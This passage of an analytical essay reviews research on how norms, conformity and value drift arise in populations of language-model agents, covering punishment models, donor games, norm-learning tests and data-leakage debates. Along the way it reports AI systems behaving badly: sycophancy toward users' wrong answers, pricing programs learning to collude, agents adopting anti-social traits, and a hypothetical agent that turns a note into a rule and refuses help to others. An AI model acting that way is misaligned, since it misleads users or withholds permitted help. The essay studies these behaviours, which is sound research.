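Outside these two-way choices, the evidence for lock-in is weaker. *ValueFlow* (Liu, Liu and Shen, 2026) measured how 56 human values, such as true friendship and social power, pass between agents. An agent answered questions about a value after reading five other answers, some of which the experimenters had pushed to an extreme. Another model scored each answer from 0 to 10. The paper defined an agent's susceptibility as the number of points its score moved when the average score of the answers it read moved by one point.

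Average susceptibility ranged from 0.32 for Llama 3.3 70B to 0.61 for Gemma 3 27B. It also varied greatly between values. Agents were hard to sway on friendship and self-discipline, and much easier on preserving their public image.

Judging by these figures, disturbances should fade. If five agents answer, five more read their answers and reply, and so on, each round should multiply the original shift by roughly the susceptibility. After three rounds, a susceptibility of 0.28 would leave about 2% of the shift and one of 0.98 about 94%. Liu and colleagues saw this pattern when they ran such a chain. A straight-line response with a slope below 1 has only one resting point, so the group may recover slowly but can't get stuck. De Marzo's groups could get stuck because their response was steeper than 1 in the middle, possibly because their agents had to name one of two labels, whereas Liu's could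 move part of the way.

To separate the influence of the agents from that of the network, Liu and colleagues also placed the same agents in different networks, disturbed one of them, and measured how far the final answers moved. The effect was larger when the disturbed agent was central or could reach more of the agents that gave the final answers, and smaller when it also read the output of many undisturbed agents. In a more realistic test with a planner, a drafter and a reviser, they gave a value-laden instruction only to the planner, and almost all of the instruction's effect remained at the end.

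Even a single agent's susceptibility depended partly on the answers it read. It was higher when the five answers were varied than when they were nearly identical, although their average was about the same. Liu and colleagues suspect that the differences between models come from later training, but they didn't test this.

In *Human Values Matter*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) changed the agents' values and kept the setting fixed. They put 25 GPT-4o agents in a simulated community where they worked in shared factories, used up resources every day, and could give to or attack one another. An agent that ran out of resources left the population. The researchers used prompts to strengthen or remove one value at a time, in anything from a quarter of the agents to all of them.

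When every agent lacked benevolence, the population quickly collapsed. Outcomes changed abruptly once about 25% of agents lacked it, rather than worsening in proportion to their number. Zhang and colleagues estimated two balance points for the population, a high one to which it tends to return and a lower one below which it tends to collapse. The gap between them was about 19 residents normally and 5 without benevolence. Changing the members moved the balance points themselves, whereas the push in De Marzo's experiment moved the group from one resting point to another.

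Some effects were hard to predict from the values. Removing respect for tradition made the community slightly more stable, and stronger benevolence went along with more sycophancy. But these values came from prompts, and the community was unusually harsh, so the thresholds may not apply to values learned in training or to agents with plenty of resources.

Distortion in a population of agents can have causes other than social influence. In *The Failure Happens Before the Drift*, Atif, Saha and Choudhury (2026) gave about 1,200 agents the backgrounds and values of real World Values Survey respondents and had them talk repeatedly in pairs. Another model judged which values each agent expressed.

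| Model | Expressed its assigned values at first | Drifted later | Final share with traditional, survival-oriented values (10.3% assigned) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 44.2% | 1.9% | 18.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 44.6% | 3.9% | 37.2% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 32.1% | 6.4% | 39.2% |

"Survival-oriented" is the survey's term for people who put economic and physical security ahead of self-expression. Most of the distortion in the last column was there almost from the start, because the agents never took on the values they had been given. The later drift is far too small for convergence through conversation to explain it. At most 6.4% of Gemma's agents changed after their first two conversations, while the share that was survival-oriented grew by nearly 29 percentage points.

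Atif and colleagues attribute this to tendencies left by pre-training and alignment. In a smaller test with 82 agents, they removed the demographic details from the prompts, and the share of GPT-4o agents that expressed their assigned values rose to 71%. Each agent had a partner in the first two conversations, so social influence could already have had some effect there. Even so, someone who compared only the assigned values with the final ones would have concluded that interaction caused a change that mostly came from the model and its prompt.

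Competition may cause more drift than conversation does. *Mitigating Misalignment Contagion by Steering with Implicit Traits* (2026) reports that agents with default prompts took on anti-social traits after competitive games, especially against malicious opponents. Repeating the system prompt often made this worse.

### Whether a shared opinion is a norm

De Marzo's stuck groups meet half of the definition of a norm. Another pattern was possible, and each agent's choice depended on what the others chose. But no agent reacted to dissent itself. Agents lost no points, help or standing by disagreeing, and had no evident stake that the others could affect. If one agent departed from the majority, the only result was that the next agent saw a slightly smaller majority and became slightly more likely to depart from it too. In a population with a norm, the others' reactions would discourage the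 deviation.

The lack of punishment doesn't rule out a social norm on every account. In *The Rules We Live By*, Bicchieri says that social norms "may not be enforced at all", because some people conform just because they find others' expectations reasonable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *The Psychology of Normative Cognition* puts more weight on enforcement, and describes norms as typically showing up in regularities that social sanctions and pressure maintain. But Bicchieri's definition still depends on what people think others expect of them, and the prompt in this experiment gave an agent no sign that any other agent cared what it chose.

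The closest match in her scheme is a descriptive norm, such as a fashion, which people follow because they want to do what others do. But the agents may not have that motive. An agent might copy the majority because it treats a popular opinion as more likely to be right, or because its training text contains many conversations in which people agree. These shared opinions are therefore better described as conformity than as norms.

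They do resemble real norms in one way. Bicchieri describes how a practice can survive although most people privately dislike it. For example, many women in a community might not want to wear a veil, but each sees the others wearing one and concludes that they believe in it. Gemma's agents were in a similar position when they all supported the opinion they leaned against, because the list showed everyone's answer but not what anyone would have said in a divided group. But the women also expect disapproval if they stop, while the agents in the experiment faced none.

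## How punishment, reward and inheritance select one norm among many

An agent in the opinion experiments could disagree with all the others and lose nothing, but an agent that jumps the queue on the hypothetical server loses the others' help. Penalties like this greatly widen the range of rules that a group can keep. Boyd and Richerson (1992) state this result in their title, *Punishment allows the evolution of cooperation (or anything else) in sizable groups*. If punishment can stabilise anything, something else has to explain why a group has the rule it has.

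### Why almost any rule can last

A later model by Henrich and Boyd (2001), in *Why People Punish Defectors*, contains the result in a simple form. Each member of a group either complies with a rule, which costs something, or doesn't. Then every punisher in the group imposes a penalty on every member who didn't comply. Ignoring mistakes, complying pays when

n × p × s > c

where n is the size of the group, p is the share of members who punish, s is what each punisher takes from a violator, and c is the cost of complying.

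Suppose a group has 20 agents, each agent loses 6 points by complying with a norm, and each punisher takes 1 point from a violator. If 5 agents punish, a violator loses 5 points instead of 6, so it does better by breaking the norm. If 8 punish, it loses 8 points and would have done better to comply. The threshold is 6 punishers, or 30% of the group. If each punisher took 3 points, the threshold would fall to 2 punishers, or 10%.

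The inequality has no term for the rule's benefits. In Henrich and Boyd's model, the benefits of compliance go equally to everyone, including violators, so they cancel out when an agent compares complying with violating. A rule that takes 6 points from each agent who follows it is therefore equally stable whether it helps nobody or doubles the group's output. A useless rule is even easier to sustain if agents lose fewer points by following it. If they had to end every message with the word "amber" and lost 0.1 points by doing so, a single punisher would be enough.

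The same agents with the same payoffs could therefore keep the first-come rule if enough of them punish queue-jumping, or shortest-job-first if enough of them punish agents that run long jobs early. If too few of them punish anything, they will have no rule. *Cultural Evolution of Human Cooperation* (Richerson, Boyd and Henrich, 2002) uses this kind of result to help explain why human populations with the same environment and technology often have quite different institutions.

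Training may still affect how much weight an agent gives to losing help, which changes s, and how readily it punishes, which changes p. But a disposition to punish whoever breaks the local rule doesn't determine what that rule is.

### Who pays for the punishment

So far, punishing has not lowered the punisher's own payoff. If it does, an agent that complies but leaves the punishing to others does better than one that punishes. Economists and biologists call such an agent a second-order free rider.

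In the group of 20, suppose agents break the rule by mistake 1% of the time and an agent loses 0.5 points each time it punishes a violator. When everyone else complies and punishes, a punisher loses about 20 × 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.1 points per round. This loss is small, but if agents copy whoever has the highest score, punishers will slowly become rarer. Once fewer than 30% of agents punish, agents score higher by breaking the rule, and the norm collapses.

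Agents could also punish those who fail to punish. The political scientist Robert Axelrod called such a rule a metanorm. In 2024, Horiguchi and colleagues adapted his metanorm game for language-model agents, and the agents developed metanorms by talking to one another. But a metanorm must also be enforced, which seems to require another rule for punishing agents that don't punish the non-punishers, and so on without end.

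Henrich and Boyd stop the regress with conformity. In their model, people partly copy the most successful members and partly copy the majority, and α is the weight on the majority. Without punishment, conformity can maintain a costly rule only if α is above 0.5, which they consider extremely unlikely, because useful new practices could then never spread. Once punishment is common, conformity only has to make up for the small cost of punishing the occasional mistake. The weight it needs is roughly

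α ≈ e × k / s

where e is the rate of mistakes and k is the cost of punishing one violator. With the numbers above, α is 0.01 × 0.5 / 1 = 0.005, or half of one percent. Each further level of punishment needs even less, because it comes into play only when someone breaks the rule and someone else then fails to react. However weak conformity is, it will be strong enough at some level, and that level then makes it worthwhile to punish at the level below, all the way down to the original rule.

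Language models may well conform more than enough for this, judging by how strongly the agents in the opinion experiments followed the majority. But those agents were choosing opinions, and an agent that copies a popular opinion might not copy a habit of punishing others that leaves it worse off.

Krasnow, Delton and colleagues (2015), in *Group Cooperation without Group Selection*, think that people have drawn too much from the "anything else" result. They point out that Boyd and Richerson had two models. In the first, punishment made free riders cooperate, which could make up for what the punisher lost by punishing, and the population settled into a mixture of punishers, free riders and cooperators who didn't punish. Only in the second, where punishers also punished non-punishers, could punishment stabilise any behaviour, cooperative or not. Krasnow and colleagues doubt that real people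 punish in that way. In their own simulations, agents punish only some of the time, recognise those who have punished them, and belong to several groups. Punishers then gain at least as much as they lose by punishing, even in fairly large groups.

If they are right about people, the range of norms is narrower than the title suggests. An agent that punishes because it profits from the violator's later cooperation has no reason to enforce the word "amber". But the dispute is about how humans evolved, and developers can build agents that work differently. For example, an agent prompted to report every breach of the group's rules, and every failure to report one, behaves like the punisher in Boyd and Richerson's second model.

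Some punishments save the punisher work, as when the server agents refuse to help a queue-jumper. But an outsider who sees only the refusal can't tell whether it was punishment or selfishness, so this kind of enforcement depends on what the agents know about one another.

### Agents that learn together

Up to this point the agents' weights have stayed fixed. When agents train together, their social history takes place inside training.

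Suppose two agents learn which side of a corridor to keep to, and each gets 1 point when they choose the same side. If the first keeps left with probability u and the second with probability v, the expected reward is

J = uv + (1 − u)(1 − v)

Training raises u if doing so raises J. The slope of J with respect to u is 2v − 1, so the first agent moves towards the left if the second keeps left more than half the time, and towards the right otherwise. The second agent responds to the first in the same way. If both learn in small steps of equal size, they end up on the left when u + v starts above 1 and on the right when it starts below. The starting values come from the agents' random initial weights. A researcher who had only the formula for J could predict that the agents would agree, but not which side they would choose.

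The corridor case differs from the letter game in that each agent finishes training with a disposition to keep left, which it follows even the first time it meets a stranger. The agent acquired this bias from the norm, but someone who tested it alone would find a clear individual bias and might wrongly conclude that the norm came from the agent.

Larger systems work similarly. Toquebiau, Botoko Ekila and colleagues (2026), in *Cultural Evolution Drives the Emergence of Conventions in Neural Emergent Communication*, trained populations of small neural networks to communicate about pictures. One agent sees a scene, such as three colours, and picks a symbol for one item. Another sees the symbol and the shuffled scene, and tries to point to that item. Both get a reward of 1 if the second agent chooses correctly and 0 otherwise. The symbols have no meaning at first, and the reward doesn't link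 any symbol to any colour. The populations still came to share a system of symbols, and systems that were more fully shared were easier to learn.

Besides rewarding success, Toquebiau and colleagues trained each listener to imitate the speaker's choice of symbol, with a weight of 0.2 against a weight of 1 for identifying the item. When an exchange failed, only the listener learned. The tendency to share a vocabulary therefore largely reduces to the training objective, which had a degree of conformity written directly into it, but the vocabulary itself doesn't, because it came from the population's history.

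In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020), the economist Emilio Calvano and colleagues let pricing programs learn by trial and error in a simulated market, with each program rewarded for its own profit. The programs learned to charge more than competing sellers normally would, and they kept prices high by a kind of punishment. When the experimenters made one program cut its price, the other cut its price too, and then both gradually raised their prices again. The economists ran the same set-up 1,000 times, and the final prices varied. The reward explains why the programs learned strategies that earned high profits, but many pairs of strategies could do so, and random exploration early in a run influenced which pair they learned.

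In that market, punishment supported a rule that was useful at least to the sellers. *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement* (Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2020) examines rules that are useful to nobody. Its agents learned to forage for berries, some of which were poisonous. The poison took effect only after a delay, so agents had trouble working out which berry had harmed them. When eating the poisonous berry was taboo, other agents punished whoever ate it, which helped the agents learn to avoid it.

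The experimenters then added a second taboo, against a harmless berry. The agents lost a source of food and spent effort on enforcement. But they learned to punish violations and to comply with both taboos faster and more reliably, and they did better in the middle stages of learning. Koster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2022) explain in *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents* that enforcing a rule is a skill that takes practice. The silly rule gave the agents more occasions to practise, so they enforced the important rule better.

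The agents didn't choose either taboo, so the study can't show how a population would settle on one silly rule over another. It does show that agents can learn to enforce a rule with no benefit of its own, and that the rules in force during training affect how agents treat other rules. If we moved agents from the two groups to a new place with a new taboo, those trained with the silly rule might well enforce the new taboo better, at least if we moved them halfway through their training.

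None of these agents were pre-trained on text, whereas language models that train together would start with dispositions from pre-training. In the corridor game, that would be like starting both agents with a 0.9 probability of choosing the left. The reward would still allow either side, but we could predict which one the agents would settle on.

### Strategies passed on as advice

A population can also keep a norm while its members come and go. Vallinder and Hughes (2024), in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, studied this with language models whose weights stayed fixed. Twelve copies of one model play a "donor game" in which each starts with 10 units of a resource. The agents are paired at random in every round, and one agent in each pair, the donor, decides how much to give up. The other receives twice that amount. The roles alternate and no two agents meet twice, so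 a recipient can't repay its donor directly. A donor can benefit from giving only if later donors see that it was generous and give to it in turn.

If nobody gives anything, everyone finishes with 10 units. If every donor gives everything, half the agents hold 30 units after the first round and half hold none, and each later round doubles the total. After twelve rounds the average is 30,720 units. The group therefore gains far more when donors cooperate, although any single donor does better in the short run by keeping its units.

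Before playing, each agent writes a one-sentence strategy. After the game, the six agents with the most resources survive, and six new agents replace the rest. The new agents read the survivors' strategies and scores, then write their own strategies. This continues for ten generations. Donors see how much the recipient last gave, how much the agent who received that donation had given the round before, and so on for up to three steps.

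Vallinder and Hughes told the agents to maximise their final number of units and said that the best-performing half would survive. Neither instruction mentions generosity, fairness or reputation. The researchers ran the game five times with each of three models from 2024, then repeated it, also letting donors spend units to take away twice as many from the recipient.

| Model | Change in average donation per generation (best run) | Encounters that involved punishment, when available | Effect of the punishment option on resources |
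|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | +4.35% | 0.06% | Rose |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | +1.23% | 14.29% | Fell sharply |
| GPT-4o | −1.65% | 1.65% | Changed little |

The game and the instructions were the same for all three, so the differences between the rows must come from the models. This seems to favour the reductionist view. But it isn't clear which part of training is responsible, and the intended objectives were presumably similar, since no company tries to train a model to ruin other agents with fines.

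Results also varied between runs of the same model. Without punishment, Claude groups became cooperative in three of five runs. First-generation agents gave an average of 50%, 53% and 54% of their units in those three runs, and 44% and 47% in the other two. Vallinder and Hughes suspect that a society ends in mutual defection if early generosity falls below a threshold. Five runs are weak evidence for this, because even if early generosity had no effect, the two runs with the lowest starting figures would be the two failures one time in ten. The runs are stronger evidence that identical copies with identical instructions can end up with different levels of cooperation, since the runs differed at the start only in the random sampling of the first strategies.

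It is harder to say how inheritance contributed. Selection might have favoured generous agents because others rewarded them, and in the best Claude run the survivors were increasingly generous in six of the generations, compared with two in the best GPT-4o run. But new agents didn't just copy the advice they read. New Claude agents were often more generous than the survivors who had advised them, and new GPT-4o agents were often less generous. If every newcomer shifts the strategy in the same direction, the group will drift that way even if selection has no effect, and the tenth generation will mainly reflect a disposition the model had all along. Vallinder and Hughes note that a proper test would put new agents into an unchanging background population, which they didn't do.

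The punishment results also need careful interpretation, because Claude agents may have punished too rarely for the punishments themselves to have made their societies richer. Twelve agents playing twelve rounds have 72 encounters, and each generation played the game twice, so five runs of ten generations make 7,200 encounters. If the figure of 0.06% covers all of them, Claude agents punished about four times in total. The threat of punishment might have made the societies richer, since the prompt warned agents that others could punish them, or the improvement might be luck. Gemini agents punished in one encounter out of seven, and their punishments mostly destroyed resources. The inequality gives the condition under which punishment can sustain a rule, but a group can also punish often without having a meaningful rule.

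Refusing to donate was the more important sanction, and it depends on reputation. In the standard theory, a rule of giving only to those who have given can keep out free riders if the chance of knowing a recipient's record exceeds what the donor gives up divided by what the recipient gains. Here the recipient gains twice what the donor gives up, so that chance must be above one half. Under a simple version of the rule, an agent that refuses a free rider looks like a free rider itself. More careful norms treat that refusal as justified. Vallinder and Hughes cite theoretical work which found that eight such norms can keep cooperation stable when reputations are just "good" or "bad". So a group that we know to be stable and cooperative could still be following any of the eight.

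When Vallinder and Hughes cut the record available to agents from three steps to one, cooperation grew less among Claude agents. Changing the multiplier from 2 to 1.5 or 3 didn't alter the overall pattern.

By the tenth generation the strategies had become elaborate. One first-generation Claude agent planned to open with 40% and then match the average of recent donations. One of its successors opened with 62%, weighted three earlier donations at 76%, 19% and 5%, and added 7% "in the final 14% of rounds". The agents never knew how many rounds there would be, so this last clause never took effect. It could survive selection because an agent with the clause scored exactly as well as one without it.

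### What happens to advice on the way

Groups of people can inherit norms in much the same way. *Cultural evolution in the laboratory* (Baum and Richerson, 2025) describes a game in which groups of ten students could contribute money to a common pool or keep it, and could pay to punish those who kept it. Punishment worked better when more people joined in. Later groups heard the previous group's written advice read aloud, or included some of its members. Over the generations, the groups coordinated their punishment better.

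Passing a rule on can also change what kind of rule it is. *Norms emerge through iterated learning* describes chains of people who taught one another about, for example, poisonous berries. The first person learned only that eating them was inadvisable. By the fourth generation, people inferred that eating them was forbidden and that anyone who did so could be punished. Teachers increasingly shortened the lesson to a bare instruction, such as "Don't eat the purple berries!", and learners took bare instructions to be prohibitions, so a prohibition could arise without anyone in the chain wanting one.

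Language-model agents could plausibly do the same, since they often summarise their notes to save space. Suppose a server agent records that long jobs before noon tend to delay everyone. Its successor shortens this to "no long jobs before noon", and the next agent starts refusing to help agents that run such jobs. Summarising the note would have turned a practical tip into a norm, although no agent was previously disposed to enforce anything about long jobs.

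### Newcomers who get no advice

If nobody writes the rule down, a newcomer has to infer it from what others do. *NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests how well much newer models do this. The newcomer enters a small simulated place, such as a café, where a hidden norm applies to everyone and at least one of the other agents breaks it. It also has its own errand, such as ordering at the counter and then leaving. The 50 norms are deliberately arbitrary, such as queuing in a zigzag, so that a model can't just recall them from its training text. Any agent that breaks the norm gets a red X that everyone can see. The newcomer has 200 steps to learn the norm and is then tested in new situations.

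Claude Opus 5 finished its errand without breaking the norm in 55.3% of tests, GPT-5.6 Sol in 44.0% and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 24.0%. When Li and colleagues told GPT-5.6 Sol the norm, its score rose to 90.7%, so its main difficulty was working out the norm rather than following it. The human score of 88.0% counts only the best performance on each norm, so a typical person would have scored lower.

The models' stated beliefs about the norm improved most after they broke it themselves, less after they saw another agent penalised, and hardly at all after they saw others comply. In one case, GPT-5.6 Sol believed that agents had to keep a certain distance from members of another group. It watched other agents come closer 173 times without a penalty, but revised its belief only when its own move received a red X.

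The design may exaggerate the contrast. A newcomer's context held the last ten steps and a lasting record of violations but not of compliance, so most of those 173 moves were gone before they might have accumulated as evidence. That can't explain why the models also learned less from other agents' penalties than from their own. Li and colleagues also fine-tuned a small model on some norms and tested it on others from the same family, but its success rate rose from zero to only 13.7% at best, and it still learned almost nothing from watching others.

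Newcomers like these make a norm hard to maintain, because the group has to punish each one before it learns the norm. If the rates of both mistakes, breaking the rule and failing to punish, rise from 1% to 20% in the group of 20, the points a punisher loses per round rise from about 0.1 to 1.6. The weight on conformity needed to keep agents punishing rises from 0.005 to about 0.1. Groups of AI agents may therefore find unwritten norms hard to pass on. Norms written into a prompt, a memory file or a shared page have a much better chance, because newcomers can read them, just as newcomers in the donor game could read what their predecessors recommended.

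Li and colleagues scripted the other agents and chose the norms, so these results cover only newcomers who couldn't change anyone else's behaviour. In a real population, ten newcomers who all misread a rule in the same way might replace it.

### When agents' text becomes training text

Vallinder and Hughes intended the generations in their game as a simplified picture of how companies release one model after another. Their agents inherited only through prompts, and the weights never changed. Real successors can also inherit through their weights, since developers train new models partly on text that older models wrote. For example, the advice conversations that did much to reduce blackmail in Claude contained replies that Claude had rewritten. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) treats generating agentic data as a regular part of producing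 training data, and lists amplified biases as one of the risks of doing so.

We can follow a norm around this loop with the server agents. Suppose that half of the queues in human text are first-come and half are shortest-job-first, and that a model trained on this text has no preference between them. By chance, its first large population settles on first-come. The agents leave messages, logs and advice, and some of these end up in the text on which developers train the next model. If a model simply reproduces the proportions in its text, its preference for first-come will be

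d = (1 − w)h + wx

where h is the share of first-come queues in the human text, x is their share in the agents' text, and w is the share of all examples of queueing that come from agents. With h = 0.5, x = 1 and w = 0.3, the new model prefers first-come 65% of the time. If the first population had settled on shortest-job-first, x would be 0 and the new model would prefer first-come only 35% of the time. Developers could have used the same human text, the same loss formula and the same first model in both cases.

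A researcher who tests the new model before it interacts with other agents will already find the preference, which is an individual bias by the definitions used so far. When copies of the model then form first-come queues, training will explain their norm, but the relevant part of that training was a record of what an earlier population happened to do.

This also makes it hard to say which objective a norm would reduce to. The formula for prediction loss is the same for both models, but social history has changed the text it averages over. The reward score could shift too, if the people who rate answers get used to how agents behave and begin to prefer it. Even if the second population's norm reduces to the second model's objective, that explains the second norm partly by the first, and whether the first norm reduces to a training objective is still an open question.

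How far this happens in practice depends on quantities that outsiders mostly can't see. Developers filter their training text, and agents' messages about queues may be too small a share of it to matter. Models also don't reproduce proportions as closely as the formula assumes. And if the text comes from a thousand separate populations, split about evenly between the two rules, then x is close to 0.5 and the new model has no preference. A rule that one population settled on by accident is most likely to reach the next model's weights when that population is very large, or when many populations read the same shared records and so adopt the same rule. To undo this, developers would have to find and remove the old agents' text or train the new model against the preference, since inspecting the loss formula wouldn't help.

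## Whether the agents repeat norms learned from human text

Models still learn mostly from text written by people, and some of that text describes norms. Examples include novels in which people queue, etiquette guides, and decades of research on how groups form conventions. A group of agents that seems to develop a new norm might only be repeating one that people have already described.

Barrie and Törnberg (2025) make this case against the letter game in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*. Suppose the agents in one group settle on a letter by adjusting to one another, while those in another group recognise a well-known experiment and reproduce its published results. Each group agrees on a letter, so an observer who sees only the agreement can't tell which process produced it.

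### What the models knew about the game

Barrie and Törnberg tested whether 14 models recognised the game by giving them the rules from the original prompt and asking three questions: whether the set-up resembled any known theory in social science, what the best move was after a success, and how the game would converge globally. They asked each model ten times, had GPT-4.1 mark the answers, and checked the marks by hand.

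Most of the models identified a coordination game and answered that a player should repeat a successful choice. Fewer, though still many, predicted the outcome correctly. In the answer that Barrie and Törnberg reproduce, GPT-4.1 predicted that players would keep to the first choice on which they matched, and compared this to the way conventions form in societies, but it didn't identify the game as the naming game.

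Newer models seem to recognise experiments more often. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2025) reports a test in which six frontier models read the instructions from 576 simulation studies and correctly inferred the aim in 65.2% of cases. Older models did so in 50.8% of cases in an earlier pilot, but the pilot covered only 39 papers, so some of the rise could come from the choice of studies. The newer models recognised about 95% of bargaining games and about 63% of coordination games, of which there were only a few.

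A model may recognise a game when someone asks about it without using that knowledge during play. Barrie and Törnberg worded their question in a way that invited the models to look for a theory, whereas the original prompt asked for a letter and a reason. *Machine Spirits* (2026), a study of LLM traders in simulated asset markets, also searched for signs of such recognition in the reasons that models wrote as they traded. OpenAI's o3 used the word "laboratory" 311 times in 1,800 of these reasons, usually while working out how to earn more, but most of the other telltale words it used appeared only once or twice. This check can miss knowledge that a model uses without mentioning it. It isn't possible for the letter game, because the experimenters cut off each answer after six tokens, which left no room for the reason.

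### Whether the code forced agreement

Barrie and Törnberg also argue that the experiment's code made agreement trivial. They say it contains the deletion rule from the simple mathematical naming game, in which agents that match drop all their other words. That would bias later rounds towards whichever letter had just succeeded.

In their *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli defend the deletion rule as a standard part of such experiments. This seems to concede more than they needed to, because in the original study Ashery and colleagues describe the rule only for the mathematical model and say their program offered the language models the full list of letters in every round.

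The agents' behaviour supports that description. The Llama 3.1 group that started with only successful rounds of Q in memory still drifted to M, which couldn't have happened if each agent could name only its last successful letter. The version of Llama 3.1 that had only been pre-trained also chose the other string 53% of the time after one successful round with the string XtmT2C. The fine-tuned model's strong tendency to repeat a success therefore seems to come from the model and not from the code.

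*Microscopic dynamics of consensus formation in multi-agent LLM Naming Games* (2026) describes a version of the game that separates the effect of the game's mathematical rule from the effect of the model. A listener sees its own list of words and a word from the speaker, and answers yes or no. Under the rule, it should say yes exactly when the word is on its list. A model can break the rule by refusing a word it has, at rate 1 − π, or by accepting a word it doesn't have and discarding its list, at rate φ. If π = 1 and φ = 0, the model contributes nothing beyond the rule.

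### Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli's answer

To check for data leakage, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli first asked eight models, five times each, whether they were playing against one player or a whole population. Every answer was one player. That is a natural reading of the prompt, which mentions only Player 1 and Player 2. But most research on the naming game is about populations, so the models were probably not drawing on that research, though they could still have used general knowledge of two-player games.

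The strategy models recommend when asked would also have stopped the group from agreeing. GPT-4.1 predicted that rational players would "lock in" to their first success. Suppose agents 1 and 2 match on M while agents 3 and 4 match on Q. If all four keep their letters, agents 1 and 3 will fail every time they meet. The real groups reached agreement because some agents gave up letters that had worked.

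Knowing that groups converge also doesn't give an agent a reason to prefer one letter, such as M, over another. Barrie and Törnberg say little about collective bias. This bias differed between models, so it is hard to explain as a published result that all the models repeated.

The last argument is that committed minorities overturned an established convention when they were large enough. Agents following a script in which conventions last should have ignored them. A critic could reply that the agents may have learned about tipping points from the research literature. But they could hardly have been aiming for a published threshold, because the thresholds in the letter game varied widely between models and no agent could see what share of the group was dissenting.

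These arguments show that the agents weren't simply reproducing an outcome they already knew, but human text may still have influenced how they played. An agent might have learned from stories, manuals and game theory to repeat what works and change when it stops working. Agents with that habit could reach agreement and also give in to a determined minority. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli accept this possibility and don't consider it a problem, since the prompt rewards matching.

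Barrie and Törnberg are right that agreement alone is weak evidence of anything new. But two explanations that predict the same agreement can still make different predictions about which option wins and what happens when someone disturbs the group. Ashery and colleagues also ran groups of Llama 3 agents with pairs of random six-character strings, 20 times for each pair, and the groups still tended to favour one string. Human text presumably contains no custom about such strings. Conventions can also form without any human text. Toquebiau and colleagues trained small networks on none, and the networks still came to share a set of symbols.

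### When the payoffs contradict the textbook

Data leakage may be a bigger problem in other games. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli chose a game with equivalent options partly to limit leakage. They report that in informal trials in 2024, most models gave the existing literature as the basis for their choices in the ultimatum game. In that game, one player proposes how to split a sum, and neither gets anything if the other rejects the offer, as people often do when it is low.

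Bin Tareaf (2026), in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, changed the payoffs so that a player who rejected an offer received 40 points out of 100. A player who wants points should then reject anything below 40 and accept anything above it. Twelve open-weight models received the same offers, from 10 to 50 points. Only one model set its threshold for accepting offers at 40. Two moved theirs part of the way, two moved theirs in the wrong direction, and three never had a threshold. Another developed a threshold only after the change, and set it at the human value, not 40.

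That last model does seem to have been repeating a human result. Most of the other failures look more like confusion, since a model that had memorised how people play should at least have had a threshold. So a model that ignores its incentives isn't necessarily copying human behaviour.

Bin Tareaf also ran a naming game, in which the agents at first seemed to agree with little negotiation because they preferred the same names. This shared preference came partly from the prompt, which listed the names in the same order for every agent, so training doesn't explain all of it. When each agent got its own order, agreement took one and a half to two and a half times as long for seven of the eight models, and groups of the eighth no longer agreed reliably. The letter game avoided this effect of order by reshuffling the letters for each agent in every round.

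### Conformity without a community

Anagnou and Salge use the term "emulated regularity" for a human pattern that a model reproduces from its training text although its own population never maintained it. The term is an analogy with software that imitates another machine, such as a program that lets a laptop run an old console game without the console's circuits. Similarly, a model may go along with a majority although nobody has ever ridiculed it for disagreeing.

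They also describe emulated stakes, which come from a model's training rather than its prompt. For example, a model might act as though others' approval mattered to it. Other agents could then influence it by giving or withholding approval, whether or not the model has any feelings about it.

Their main example of an emulated regularity comes from *Conformity in Large Language Models* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024). In its Asch-style test, up to nine scripted participants gave wrong answers to questions that a model had answered correctly on its own. The model often switched to the group's answer, especially when it had initially been less confident.

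Zhu and colleagues tested four small models before and after instruction tuning, the fine-tuning that teaches a model to follow requests. Tuning made all four conform less. The drop was large for Llama 3 and Gemma 2 but small for Mistral and Qwen2, which had conformed little even before tuning. The models already conformed before tuning, which suggests that their conformity came from pre-training. But Llama 3 conformed much more than Mistral and Qwen2 before tuning, even though all three had been pre-trained with the same kind of prediction loss, so that kind of loss doesn't by itself determine how much a model conforms. The three models differed in both design and training text, and this comparison can't separate their effects.

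Sycophancy showed the same pattern. On trivia questions, the pre-trained Llama 3 8B went along with a user's wrong answer 63% of the time, compared with 25% for the tuned version. We would expect the opposite if tuning were the main source of sycophancy in this model. However, a pre-trained model isn't built for conversation, and it may simply have continued the text it was given.

Some of this conformity may not be social. Zhu and colleagues found that a tuned Llama 3 model attended heavily to the repeated answer. When they replaced the separate replies with one sentence saying that everyone had chosen that answer, conformity fell substantially. The majority was still unanimous, so if the effect were social, conformity should have stayed about the same. Part of the effect probably came from a tendency to copy repeated tokens.

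Copying norms from human text could also explain a result in *Do as We Do, Not as You Think* (2025), where Llama 3 70B's conformity fell from 69.9% to 32.6% as the majority shrank from six to three. But the same explanation doesn't account for why Qwen2 72B, in one version of the test, conformed more often after one of the six dissented.

### Accuracy or acceptance

In 1955 the psychologists Morton Deutsch and Harold Gerard distinguished two reasons people conform. A person may think the group is probably right or may want its acceptance. The difference matters for norms because a group can withdraw acceptance from a member who deviates. Zhu and colleagues' experiment can't separate the two motives, since most of their questions had correct answers.

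Bito, Nishimoto and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity*, used a question with no correct answer. In their scenario, the twenty members of a meeting vote on whether to display a banana or an apple in a room. The prompt tells the model that it privately prefers one fruit and that the colleagues it asked prefer the other. The researchers then added one statement about the situation to the prompt and compared the model's votes with those it cast when the prompt stated the opposite.

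| What the prompt told the model | Models that conformed more (of six) |
|---|---|
| Its vote would be public, with its name attached | 4 |
| Its vote would count in its performance review | 5 |
| The colleagues were regular teammates it would work with again | 4 |
| The colleagues had seen the room and noted its colours and lighting | 5 |

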